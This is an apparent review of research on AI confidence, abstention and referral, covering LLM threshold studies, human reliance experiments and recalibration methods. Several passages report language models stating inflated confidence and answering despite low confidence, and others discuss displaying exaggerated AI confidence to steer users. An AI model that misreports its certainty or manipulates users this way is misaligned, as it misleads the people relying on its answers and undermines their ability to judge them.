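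Later work has questioned whether referral needs special training. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) compared learned referral with general-purpose measures of a model's uncertainty on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of ophthalmology data, and found the uncertainty measures promising. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) adds a third option, referring the case and showing the reviewer the AI's output. It claims to be the first test of learned referral on real medical images with annotations from human readers, so the theory had developed much further than the testing.

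Referring a case to a person can change how accurately that person judges it. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians who learned that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians without a model. A hospital should therefore measure its reviewers' accuracy on cases where they know the AI has abstained.

### Three reasons for a wrong decision

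A language model can also make the choice itself by answering or abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that tests state a confidence threshold in their instructions to make clear when a guess is worth making.

When a model answers questions it should have declined, the reason may be that its confidence score barely separates right answers from wrong ones (low metacognitive sensitivity), so no threshold works well. The score may instead be informative but the threshold wrong, either because it doesn't reflect the relative harm of wrong answers and unnecessary abstentions or because it was set as if miscalibrated scores were accurate. Or the model may have a usable score and a suitable threshold but answer even when the score falls below the threshold. The abstention rate alone can't distinguish these failures.

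### Models that do not act on their confidence

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models abstain more when the penalty for errors is larger. Ten models, all from 2025, answered questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a graduate-level science test (GPQA Diamond) and a school mathematics test (GSM8K). They were told that a right answer earned one point, abstaining earned none, and a wrong answer lost λ points. Compared with a right answer, abstaining loses one point and a wrong answer loses 1 + λ, so this is Chow's rule with r = 1 and L = 1 + λ, and a model should answer only if its confidence is above λ/(1 + λ). The penalty λ ranged from 0.1, which sets the threshold at about 9%, to 100, which sets it at about 99%.

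The models answered almost every question at every penalty, and their stated confidence hardly changed. Wang and colleagues then applied the rule themselves, keeping an answer only if its stated confidence reached the threshold. The table shows scores for five of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, divided by 1 + λ to make them comparable across penalties and averaged over penalties of 10 and higher.

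| Model | Average stated confidence | ECE | Score with the model's own decisions | Score with the rule applied from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | 0.48 | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (reasoning) | 76% | 0.47 | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 0.50 | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Qwen3-Next (reasoning) | 94% | 0.82 | −0.79 | −0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 0.73 | −0.78 | −0.46 |

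The rule improved the scores of all ten models, by 0.31 to 0.69. GPT-5 nano had lost points mainly by answering when its confidence was far below the threshold. Qwen3-Next still lost 0.37 with the rule because its stated confidence was so inflated that many wrong answers passed the threshold.

All ten models scored below zero, the score for abstaining on every question. On a test this hard, the rule helped mostly by making the models answer less. The results on GPQA Diamond are more encouraging. Nine of the ten models had positive scores on average across all penalties, and the rule still improved every one. GPT-5 mini's score, for example, rose from 0.25 to 0.32.

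The basic instructions asked for the model's "best answer", which may have discouraged abstaining. But a second version that told models to abstain if they were not confident enough made almost no difference.

The wording of the instructions can still affect how often a model abstains far more than the scoring does. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four small open models on factual questions, with scoring inspired by *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one 0 and an abstention t, so a model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds t. With t at 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions. Adding a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by less than one percentage point,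 when it should have raised it.

The models were responding to the format, so the 91% alone could give the false impression that they are careful about a high threshold. Without the added line, some models declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a higher one. This happened on up to 40% of a model's questions, and it is inconsistent with any fixed estimate of the model's chance of being right.

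Moon also told the models the probability that a proposed answer was correct and asked whether to give that answer. Their choices still hardly depended on the threshold, averaging 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. Two somewhat larger models scored 0.31 and 0.46, but they barely changed how often they abstained when answering questions themselves.

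Confidence plays a part in whether a language model abstains. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without and then with an option to abstain. Confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second far better than the other explanations they tested. In one model, Gemma 3 27B, boosting the internal activity associated with confidence made the model abstain less often, and suppressing it made the model abstain more often.

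But a model can use its confidence and still apply the wrong threshold. Moon points out that GPT-4o, one of the models in that study, abstained on 47% of questions when told to use a threshold of 10%. The questions had four options, so a random guess is right 25% of the time, and a calibrated model would never have abstained. This also fits Wang and colleagues' results, since a model with its own fixed threshold would not respond to the penalty.

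Better instructions help some models choose which answers to withhold. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) used instructions that asked models to state their confidence, announced payoffs and gave principles such as "Always tell the truth". They measured the share of wrong answers withheld minus the share of right answers withheld. Averaged over three models, this was 28.7% higher than with a cut-off on stated confidence that let through the same number of answers.

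For GPT-5 mini, however, the cut-off worked better, with 32% of the answers it let through being wrong, compared with 36% under the new instructions. The instructions offered 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know", so an answer was worth giving only if it was at least 70% likely to be right. Under these instructions, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions and got 64% of those right, averaging 0.34 points per question. Abstaining every time would have earned 0.4, and simply telling it to say "I don't know" when uncertain would have earned about 0.45.

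### A useful score with the wrong cut-off

A miscalibrated score can still support good decisions if someone finds the right cut-off for it. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested models on legal questions that each showed a passage from a court opinion and five possible descriptions of what a cited case had decided. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the correct description with one from another case, so the right answer was "none of these".

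In a pilot with 1,000 questions, GPT-6 Luna also stated its confidence. When no description was correct, it still picked one 60% of the time, and its average confidence in those wrong picks was 91%. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.29. A lawyer who wanted answers at least 85% likely to be right, and who trusted the model's stated confidence, would have accepted many of the wrong picks.

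Yet a cut-off of 90% removed many of the wrong picks, bringing them down to about the level that Demir achieved by letting a second model veto the answers. The cut-off was a point on this model's confidence scale that happened to divide the answers usefully, not a 90% chance of being right. Finding it required questions with known answers. The pilot gives no figure for the right answers lost at this cut-off, so it doesn't show whether 90% was the best choice for any given weighting of wrong picks against lost right answers.

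In the main study, Demir used a second model as a check and accepted an answer only if both models agreed. This cut Gemini 3.8 Flash's wrong citations from 18.4% of questions to 9.4%, but raised the share of questions sent to a person even though a correct description was available from 3.0% to 12.7%. On these figures, the check is worthwhile if a wrong citation is at least 1.1 times as bad as an unnecessary review. The calculation leaves out the cost of reviewing questions with no correct description, so the ratio would have to be somewhat higher for a law firm that pays for every review.

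A study of IT support tickets shows that a good cut-off can differ from the theoretical threshold. Gupta (2026), in *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, used a public set of 47,837 tickets in eight categories. The study assigns a cost of 0 to sending a ticket to the right team, 1 to sending it to a person for sorting, and 5 to sending it to the wrong team. It assumes that the person always sorts tickets correctly, so the theoretical threshold is 1 − 1/5, or 80%.

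A simple statistical classifier, trained on tens of thousands of labelled tickets, did better with a lower cut-off:

| Policy | Tickets sent automatically | Sent to the right team | Cost per ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send every ticket automatically | 100% | 84.7% | 0.763 |
| Cut-off of 50% | 81.0% | 92.1% | 0.510 |
| Cut-off of 60% | 70.5% | 95.0% | 0.472 |
| Cut-off of 80% | 48.7% | 98.2% | 0.556 |
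| Refer every ticket | 0% | | 1 |

The classifier was underconfident when it gave probabilities between 50% and 80%. The figures imply that it was right on about 88% of the tickets to which it gave a probability between 60% and 80%. That accuracy is above the theoretical threshold, so those tickets didn't need to go to a person. Between 50% and 60%, it was right on about 73%, which is below the threshold, so a person did need to see those tickets. Gupta chose the 60% cut-off using separate tickets before testing it, so the saving of 0.084 per ticket over the theoretical threshold does not come from hindsight.

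### Scores that no cut-off can rescue

The same study tested four language models on 1,000 of the tickets, each with and without examples in the instructions. None sent more than 48% of them to the right team. The models had seen only the category names and at most 24 examples, so the comparison with the trained classifier is weak evidence of their general ability. But all of them were very overconfident, with an ECE between 0.33 and 0.59.

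When given examples, GPT-4o mini stated 100% confidence for every ticket and was right about 46% of them. Anyone who trusted that confidence would have sent every ticket automatically, at a cost of about 2.7 per ticket. Recalibration replaced the 100% with 48% for every ticket, which cut the ECE from 0.54 to 0.02 and led to referring every ticket to a person, at a cost of 1 per ticket. This saved about 1.7 per ticket, but referring every ticket would have cost the same without the model.

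In seven of the eight tests, the recalibrated models referred every ticket to a person. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 handled 19 of the 1,000 tickets and got them all right, for a cost of 0.981. Less reliable people would change the threshold but probably not this conclusion. GPT-4o mini would be worth relying on only if the person sorting the tickets got a third of them wrong.

With a more informative score, recalibration can make a model worth using. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) had Qwen3-14B answer factual questions and then estimate whether each answer was right. An answer was released only if this estimate was above a threshold t, and results were averaged over t = 65% and t = 85%. A right answer scored 1 − t, a wrong one −t, and an abstention zero. The study compared the model's raw estimates with recalibrated ones and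 with estimates from a separately trained copy of the model (the "selector").

| Score used | TriviaQA questions answered | Wrong answers among those | Average score on TriviaQA | Average score on NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw estimate | 71.0% | 35.7% | −0.075 | −0.229 |
| Recalibrated estimate | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | −0.031 |
| Trained selector, recalibrated | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | −0.012 |

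The first two rows isolate the effect of calibration, because the answers, their ranking and the thresholds are the same. Recalibration alone turned a loss on TriviaQA into a small gain, mainly by withholding answers. At the 85% threshold, it released only two out of 2,000. The selector ranked answers better (AUC of 0.85 versus 0.78) and could answer 21% of the questions at that threshold.

On NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, all three methods did worse than always abstaining. The researchers had fitted the corrections to TriviaQA and did not refit them for NQ-Open. Automatic grading also marked some right answers as wrong, but the selector's score was still slightly negative after the researchers corrected the cases they had checked by hand.

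Moon found the same weakness when applying a threshold to recalibrated estimates from outside the model. With corrections fitted to the same kind of questions as those tested, this method clearly beat the models' own decisions about whether to answer at a threshold of 50%. With corrections fitted to TriviaQA and applied to PopQA, which includes many obscure facts, the models answered 29% of the questions at a threshold of 75% and scored worse than if they had answered none.

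## How people use calibrated and miscalibrated confidence

The rule for relying or referring assumes that someone compares the AI's stated probability with a threshold and acts on the result. A program can do this reliably, but a person may already have a view of the case or distrust the number. Even a careful user can therefore make worse decisions with a calibrated AI than the calculations predict.

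### A doctor with information of their own

The table describes a new set of 1,000 invented patients. A doctor forms a low or high suspicion about each patient before seeing the AI's probability, which is either 3% or 25%.

| Doctor's suspicion | AI states 3% | AI states 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 14 of 700 have cancer (2%) | 32 of 80 have cancer (40%) |
| High | 10 of 100 have cancer (10%) | 18 of 120 have cancer (15%) |

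The AI is perfectly calibrated, since 24 of the 800 patients it rates at 3% have cancer, as do 50 of the 200 it rates at 25%. The doctor's suspicion is also informative, since about 13% of the patients the doctor worries about have cancer, compared with 6% of the others. But among the patients the AI rates at 25%, cancer is more common when the doctor is not worried. This could happen if some harmless condition raises both the doctor's suspicion and the AI's estimate, while the AI also detects early cancers that doctors tend to miss.

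With a threshold of 20%, the best policy is to biopsy only the 80 patients for whom the doctor's suspicion is low and the AI's stated probability is 25%, for a net benefit of 0.020. This would seem absurd to the doctor, who would have to biopsy patients who don't look ill but not patients with the same AI score who look ill. If the doctor always treats higher suspicion or a higher AI score as a reason for a biopsy, the best they can do is biopsy all 200 patients at 25%. The net benefit is then 0.0125, which is more than a third lower than under the best policy.

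Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that there are infinitely many situations in which a rational person cannot make the best decisions, even though the AI is perfectly calibrated and the person's own confidence is informative. This can happen even if the AI's probability is exactly right given all the information it has, because the person's confidence also reflects information the AI lacks.

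"Rational" here means only that someone who would act at one pair of confidence levels would also act if either level were higher and nothing else changed. A doctor who knew the figures in the table could biopsy the right 80 patients, and most decision theorists would call that rational too. The theorem matters because few doctors would see such a table, and the pattern would be hard to discover from experience.

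### The alignment condition

The problem disappears if the AI's confidence is aligned with the person's. Alignment means that the event is at least as frequent in one group of cases as in another whenever neither the person's confidence nor the AI's is lower in the first group. The invented patients violate this condition once. When the AI states 25%, the event frequency falls from 40% among patients for whom the doctor's suspicion is low to 15% among those for whom it is high.

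If there are no violations, some policy that a rational person would follow is also the best possible one. The weaker condition, α-alignment, allows violations of up to α and ignores a share of up to α/2 of the cases at each level of the person's confidence. Some rational policy then comes within this distance of the best one:

α × (b + 1.5 × h)

The guarantee is loose. For the invented patients, α = 0.25 is enough, and b is 1 and h is 0.25 in units of net benefit. These values give a limit of 0.34 on the loss, but the actual loss is 0.0075.

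One way to achieve alignment is to make the AI multicalibrated with respect to the person's confidence. For the invented patients, the AI would give 2% or 40% when the doctor's suspicion is low and 10% or 15% when it is high. The doctor could compare these figures directly with the 20% threshold. But the doctor would have to record a suspicion before seeing the AI's output, and the developer would need enough past cases at every level of suspicion.

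Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for violations in an existing set of judgements on four tasks. People dated a painting, recognised an American city in a photograph, spotted sarcasm in an online comment, or guessed from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000. They answered and stated how confident they were, then saw an AI's confidence and could revise their own confidence. The analysis used 15,063 judgements from 471 people.

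The city task had only one violation of alignment, and it was the only task where people with the AI's advice ranked the cases better than the AI did alone. On the census task, which had the most serious violations (up to 30 percentage points), people with advice had an AUC of 79.9%, compared with 80.0% for the AI alone. These results fit the theory, but there were only four tasks and they differed in much more than alignment, so the researchers advise caution.

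### Testing alignment with a card game

In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) varied alignment within a single task, a card game for which they recruited 703 people. In each of 24 rounds, the computer drew a card from a pile of 65 red and black cards. Players saw 21 cards from the pile, guessed the colour of the drawn card and stated their confidence. They then saw the AI's probability that the card was red and could change their guess. Players won a point for each correct guess and lost a point for each wrong one.

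The AI was perfectly calibrated by design. Each probability it stated applied to two piles, one with a higher share of red cards than stated and one with a share lower by the same amount. The researchers varied alignment by choosing which cards players saw. In the least aligned group, players tended to see too few red cards from the redder pile and too many from the other. They were therefore less confident in red when red was more likely than the AI's stated probability. A second group saw a fair sample, and a third saw cards biased in the opposite direction.

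The largest violation of alignment was 0.20 in the first group, 0.06 in the second and 0.10 in the third. Players whose first guess was not the pile's more common colour were at least 15 percentage points more likely to switch to that colour in the second and third groups than in the first. Better calibration can't explain this difference, because the first group had the lowest measured expected calibration error (ECE).

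However, the theorem doesn't explain much of it either. According to the theorem, poor alignment lowers the best result a rational player can achieve, but the researchers calculated that this best result was almost the same in every group. The groups differed in how close players came to it. They also started from wrong guesses in different kinds of rounds, because they had seen different cards, so their results are not quite comparable.

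A fourth group provides a cleaner test. Its players saw cards chosen in the same way as in the least aligned group, but the researchers had used data from 302 other people to adjust the AI's probabilities to each level of player confidence. This reduced the largest violation from 0.20 to 0.12. Players chose the better colour about two percentage points more often, whether their first guess had been right or wrong, though the evidence for the gain after wrong guesses was weak. This kind of realignment therefore helped only slightly, and it required a lot of data for a very simple game.

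### Trust, agreement, reliance and value

Experiments on AI advice measure several things, and improving one doesn't necessarily improve the others. Participants may report more trust in an AI without following its advice more often. Following the advice more often helps only when it is right, and people who make fewer mistakes can still be worse off if the remaining ones are more serious.

*Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines two measures of inappropriate reliance. Over-reliance is the share of the AI's wrong answers after which the person's final decision is also wrong. Under-reliance is the share of the AI's right answers after which the person's final decision is wrong. The table applies these definitions to three invented users who each ask the same 100 yes-or-no questions, of which the AI gets 80 right. The last row counts a loss of 5 for each wrong answer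 accepted and 1 for each right answer rejected.

| | User A | User B | User C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 80 | 70 | 62 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 20 | 5 | 1 |
| Agreement with the AI | 100% | 75% | 63% |
| Over-reliance | 100% | 25% | 5% |
| Under-reliance | 0% | 12.5% | 22.5% |
| Final accuracy | 80% | 85% | 81% |
| Total cost of mistakes | 100 | 35 | 23 |

User A agrees with the AI most often, user B is the most accurate, and user C makes the best decisions for someone who weighs the two kinds of mistake this way. Most of the experiments below measured accuracy, which is the right measure of value only if both mistakes are equally bad.

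### Showing more confidence than the AI has

The best-known evidence for displaying miscalibrated confidence comes from *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022). The study used the same four tasks, with 32 questions each. Its "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants and was roughly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.074.

In a first round, 246 participants changed their response only about half the time after seeing the advice. Vodrahalli and colleagues trained a model to predict these reactions and used it to choose how to display the advice so that people's final answers would be most accurate. The resulting display made the advice look more confident, even when the original advice was close to 50%, but never changed which answer the advice favoured.

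They then recruited 50 new Americans for each task and randomly showed them either the original or the exaggerated confidence. Exaggeration made final answers more accurate on nearly all the tasks. In a test with 50 British participants on each of two tasks, it raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities, or 5.2 overall. The improvement was statistically significant when the researchers combined the data from both countries (p = 0.009).

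This probably happened because people gave too little weight to advice that was better than their own judgement. On their own in the first round, they were right on 64% of the paintings and 71% of the cities, while the advice in the later tests was right on 90% and 87%. Exaggerating the advice's confidence led them to accept more of it. In the researchers' simulations, the benefit depended on how accurate the advice was, with a predicted gain of 3.1 points when it was right 85% of the time but only 0.7 points when it was right 75% of the time.

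Two details of the design may have made exaggerated confidence look better than it is. In the first round, the researchers told participants that the advice was about 80% accurate. If they repeated that figure in the later tests, they understated the accuracy of the advice for paintings and cities, and the exaggerated display partly made up for that. The British test used only those two tasks, so the combined result gives extra weight to the tasks with the best advice.

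### Correcting for how people perceive probabilities

Another reason to change the displayed figure is that people may not perceive probabilities as stated. According to prospect theory, a model of choice under risk by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people act as if small probabilities were larger and large ones smaller. A common formula for the perceived probability is:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

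Under prospect theory's probability weighting, with γ = 0.71 (a value estimated for Americans), a stated 90% feels like 79% and a stated 10% feels like 17%. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) tested a display that reverses this distortion by showing a calibrated 79% as a little over 90% and a calibrated 17% as 10%.

In one experiment, 150 people saw 20 forecasts of rain and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people acted as loan officers and rated how likely they would be to approve each of 20 loans, before and after seeing the predicted chance of repayment. Each participant saw one of five versions of the predictions: uncalibrated, calibrated, either of these with the prospect-theory correction, or a version in which the outcomes were random. After each case, they learned the outcome and rated their trust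 in the system.

Calibration alone reduced the rain model's ECE from 0.089 to 0.008 and the loan model's from 0.064 to 0.006, but it hardly changed how closely people's decisions followed the predictions. Adding the correction to the calibrated predictions significantly increased the correlation between predictions and decisions in both experiments. Reported trust was about the same for every version except the random one, so a survey of trust would not have shown the change in behaviour.

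A higher correlation doesn't mean better decisions. User A in the invented table agrees with every answer and makes the most serious mistakes. The correction also spreads the predictions further apart, so ratings on a five-point scale could follow them more closely even if people weigh them no better. Nizri and colleagues argue against this explanation because the random version used similar probabilities and had a lower correlation. But participants given the random version could see that its predictions were failing, so they had good reason to ignore them.

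Calibration alone may have made little difference because the average correction was only a few percentage points, too small to affect someone choosing among five levels of willingness to cancel a picnic.

### People's confidence in themselves

A person's threshold for accepting an AI's answer depends on their own chance of being right, which they may misjudge. Someone who is right 60% of the time but feels 85% sure will reject an answer that is 75% likely to be right, however well calibrated the AI is.

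Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, asked 732 people to estimate, for each of 160 photographs of faces, the probability that the person pictured was over 21. A randomly chosen 493 participants saw a calibrated AI's probability for half the photographs. The researchers told them that the AI was calibrated, and better than the average person but worse than the best.

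The AI raised people's accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%. Among people of equal ability, those who were one standard deviation better calibrated about their own accuracy gained about 1.4 points more. People who were bad at the task and knew they were bad at it gained the most, nearly ten points.

About 80% of participants were overconfident when working alone, and on average their confidence exceeded their accuracy by 10.6 points. This helps explain why 68% of participants with AI help did worse than they would have by always following the AI. The AI was more accurate than 94% of people working alone, so most participants had little reason to overrule it. Overconfident people lost the most when the AI was right, while underconfident people lost the most when it was wrong.

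The researchers randomised access to the AI but not people's self-knowledge, so these results don't prove that improving someone's calibration would help them. Ma and colleagues tested this directly on the task of predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000. Their AI was calibrated and right 75% of the time.

In the first of three studies, with 94 people, those whose own confidence had a higher ECE showed more over-reliance and more under-reliance. Showing people the AI's confidence as well as its answers reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, so measuring only over-reliance would have made the display look effective. Accuracy did not change significantly.

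The second study, with 241 people and no AI, compared three ways to calibrate people's self-confidence. Asking people why they might be wrong and giving them feedback on past answers each lowered their ECE, but inviting them to bet on their answers did not. People found it mentally demanding to consider why they might be wrong, so Ma and colleagues chose feedback for the final study.

In that study, 57 people had a feedback session before working with the AI and 60 did not. Those with feedback were more likely to follow whichever was more confident, themselves or the AI. They under-relied on the AI less and had higher final accuracy, but they over-relied on it about as much as the group without feedback.

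People given feedback may have been more accurate because they got better at the task, rather than because they used the AI better. The feedback session also showed them the correct answers to practice questions, and they were already more accurate than people without feedback before seeing the AI's advice. Their average accuracy at that point was 78%, higher than the AI's, and it did not rise significantly after they saw the advice. When their first answer differed from the AI's, they were not significantly more accurate than people without feedback. The study gives good evidence that feedback makes people better at the task and more consistent in choosing the answer with higher confidence, but weaker evidence that it helps them choose correctly between their own answer and the AI's.

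The AI's calibration also matters more when people follow whichever is more confident, themselves or the AI. People trained with feedback made fewer mistakes than people without it when the AI was confident and right or unsure and wrong, but more when its confidence didn't match its correctness. If the AI had been overconfident, the training could have done harm.

### Showing less information

A designer can also change people's decisions without stating a false probability. Suppose a bank should approve a loan when the chance of repayment is above 50%, but a loan officer subtracts ten points from any probability the AI reports. The officer treats a reported 55% as 45% and wrongly refuses the loan. If the AI instead reports only that the chance is above 50%, and loans with that message have an average repayment rate of 75%, the officer subtracts ten points from 75% and approves the loan.

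*Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) develops this idea and tests it on 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors. They reviewed simplified versions of real applications and earned $0.10 for each correct decision. One group had no AI, one saw the AI's full probability, and three saw only whether that probability was above a cut-off of 30%, 50% or 70%. The best cut-off was 50%, because both kinds of mistake lost the same bonus.

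The group with the 50% cut-off was the most accurate, 4 percentage points above the group with the full probability and 6 points above the group without an AI. It also decided about 7% faster than the full-probability group. Its 4-point lead closed 40% of the gap between the full-probability group and ideal use of the information, leaving it about 6 points short. In this experiment, the applications contained no useful information beyond what the AI's signal already reflected, so the specialists could have closed the rest of the gap by always following that signal.

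Given a choice, more than half of the specialists preferred a simple signal or no AI over the full probability. Those who chose a simple signal were willing to give up over a third of their bonus per case for it.

Having less information hurts anyone who uses a different threshold. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan should require an 80% chance of repayment, and it can't tell from "above 50%" which loans qualify. Calibration still matters, mainly at the cut-off. If the AI overstates the chance of repayment by ten points there, loans with a chance just over 40% will be labeled "above 50%", and the loan officer has no way to notice.

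The best cut-off may differ even between people with the same costs, because they misread the AI in different ways. Men in the experiment gained nearly four times as much from the AI as women did, although both did about equally well without it. Using a statistical model fitted to the first experiment, Dreyfuss and Hoong predict that choosing a cut-off for each specialist from their past decisions would add another 2.5 points.

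### Learning from an underconfident AI

A miscalibrated display may also affect how people judge cases once they no longer see the AI's predictions. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, 300 novices judged the probability that a white blood cell in an image was a blast. They first made 100 judgements with the correct answer shown after each one. In the next 100, they saw the prediction of an AI that was right 94% of the time. In a final test, they saw neither predictions nor correct answers.

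In the middle phase, each participant saw one of three displays. The first gave the AI's original probabilities, which were much less certain than its accuracy justified. The second gave recalibrated probabilities, which were below 10% or above 90% for more than four fifths of the images. The third gave only the predicted cell type.

Only the underconfident display improved people's calibration in the final test, reducing their expected calibration error by about 0.046 from the first phase. Novices tended to give answers too close to 0% or 100%. Those who had seen the underconfident display became more cautious, but they did not learn which cells required more caution. Accuracy improved by three or four percentage points with all three displays, with no clear difference between them.

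Participants in the experiment gave their judgement before they saw the AI's prediction and didn't revise it, so the result can't show which display would help a doctor who uses the AI to make a diagnosis. The opposite display could be best for that purpose, since exaggerated confidence helped people in the experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues. An underconfident AI could lead a novice to reject answers that are 94% likely to be right.

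### The case for and against distorted displays

People who can use an AI's advice often give it too little weight, and calibrating its probabilities doesn't change that. A designer could argue for displaying whatever number leads to a good decision. The following invented example shows when this works. An AI is right 80% of the time at a certain level of confidence, an error carries a loss of 100, and the designer must choose between displaying an honest 80% and an exaggerated 92%.

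| User | Threshold | Shown 80% | Shown 92% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracts 12 points from the AI's figure | 75% | Refers the case, loses 5 | Relies on the AI, loses 0 |
| Believes the figure | 75% | Relies on the AI, loses 0 | Relies on the AI, loses 0 |
| Believes the figure | 85% | Refers the case, loses 0 | Relies on the AI, loses 5 |

The exaggerated display helps the first user as much as it hurts the third. It would be the better choice for a group made up mostly of sceptics with low thresholds, which describes the participants in the experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues quite well. They underused the advice even though it was usually better than their own judgement, and both kinds of mistake counted equally. The experiments give no evidence that exaggeration would help a user with a much higher threshold, such as a pharmacist who checks every answer below 99% confidence.

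Users may also learn to discount exaggerated confidence. Vodrahalli and colleagues gave no feedback during their experiment, so participants could not discover that the confidence was too high. Even with feedback, discovering this would take time. Someone who sees ten answers at 92% should expect about one to be wrong if the figure is accurate and two if the true rate is 80%, and it is hard to tell these cases apart. Over hundreds of answers, the difference becomes obvious. Users who notice it will start to subtract 12 points from the displayed figure, and the exaggeration will lose its effect. They may also stop believing the AI when it has good reason to be certain.

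Exaggerating an AI's confidence also raises a question of honesty. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their AI can mislead the user, and write that they do not propose the method for practical use. Dreyfuss and Hoong prefer a coarse but true signal, partly because of research in which manipulation eroded trust and discouraged people from using AI in the long run. The blood cell study states that its result "does not license covertly misreporting model uncertainty", and recommends keeping the calibrated probability available and clearly labelling any altered version. It is not yet known whether exaggeration would still work on people who know about it.

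A distorted number is also no longer a probability that users can compare with a threshold. A hospital that wants to calculate its own threshold, or combine the AI's output with another test, needs the calibrated probability. The loan experiment suggests that designers can improve decisions without distorting it. A simple signal at the right cut-off improved professionals' accuracy by 4 points, close to the 5.2 points that British volunteers gained from exaggerated confidence, although the tasks were too different to compare directly. An assistant that knows the user's threshold could show such a signal first and the calibrated probability on request.

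## Recalibrating the score, moving the threshold or leaving both alone

A hospital that finds its score miscalibrated can correct the probabilities, keep them and act at a different threshold, or change nothing. The right choice depends on the decision. At a threshold of 20%, the errors in the invented score don't change anyone's treatment, but at 50% they eliminate three quarters of the available net benefit.

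### Two ways to recalibrate

The statistician David Cox proposed logistic recalibration in 1958. Machine learning researchers usually call it Platt scaling. It has three steps:

1. Collect cases with known outcomes and convert each stated probability p to its log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)).
2. Fit a logistic regression of the outcome on the log odds, which gives an intercept and a slope.
3. For each new case, multiply the log odds by the slope, add the intercept, and convert the result back to a probability.

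For the 1,000 invented cases, the intercept is −0.797 and the slope is 0.809. A stated probability of 0.30 has log odds of −0.847. Recalibration changes the log odds to −1.482, which is a probability of 0.185.

Isotonic regression assumes only that the event frequency never falls as the score rises. The analyst sorts the cases from lowest to highest score and makes each one its own block, with a value of 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Whenever a block has a lower average than the one before it, the analyst merges the two, until the averages never fall. Each block's average becomes the new probability for scores in that range. Suppose six patients, sorted this way, have the outcomes 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. The second, third and fourth merge into a block with an average of 1/3, so the new probabilities are 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1 and 1. With so few patients, the method gives some of them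 a risk of exactly 0% or 100%.

| Stated probability | Observed frequency | After logistic recalibration | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.040 | 0.04 |
| 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.100 | 0.08 |
| 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.185 | 0.22 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.385 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.727 | 0.70 |

Logistic recalibration cuts the ECE from 0.0735 to 0.014, but at a threshold of 20% it makes decisions slightly worse. The 150 patients with a stated probability of 0.30 now fall below the threshold, although 22% of them have cancer, and net benefit drops from 0.084 to 0.080. Isotonic regression avoids this because, unlike logistic recalibration, it can follow bends in the calibration curve, but it needs more data to distinguish real bends from random variation.

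### Moving the cut-off

A clinic can also leave the probabilities as they are and change the score above which it biopsies patients. The table shows the net benefit of the invented score at every cut-off, for a doctor whose threshold is 20% and one whose threshold is 50%. Each doctor's threshold still sets the weight on a needless biopsy, and only the cut-off changes.

| Biopsy patients with a stated probability of at least | Biopsies | Net benefit, threshold 20% | Net benefit, threshold 50% |
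|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,000 | −0.034 | −0.654 |
| 0.15 | 600 | 0.046 | −0.286 |
| 0.30 | 350 | 0.084 | −0.076 |
| 0.60 | 200 | 0.080 | 0.008 |
| 0.90 | 80 | 0.050 | 0.032 |
| No biopsies | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The doctor with a 50% threshold does best by biopsying only patients with a score of 0.90, for a net benefit of 0.032. Perfect recalibration gives the same result. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that this always holds if the calibration curve never falls. The right cut-off is the lowest score at which the observed frequency, c(p), is at least t. The patients at or above that score are exactly those with an observed frequency of at least t, so the two methods select the same people. Moving the cut-off takes no less work than recalibrating, because finding it also requires estimating the calibration curve.

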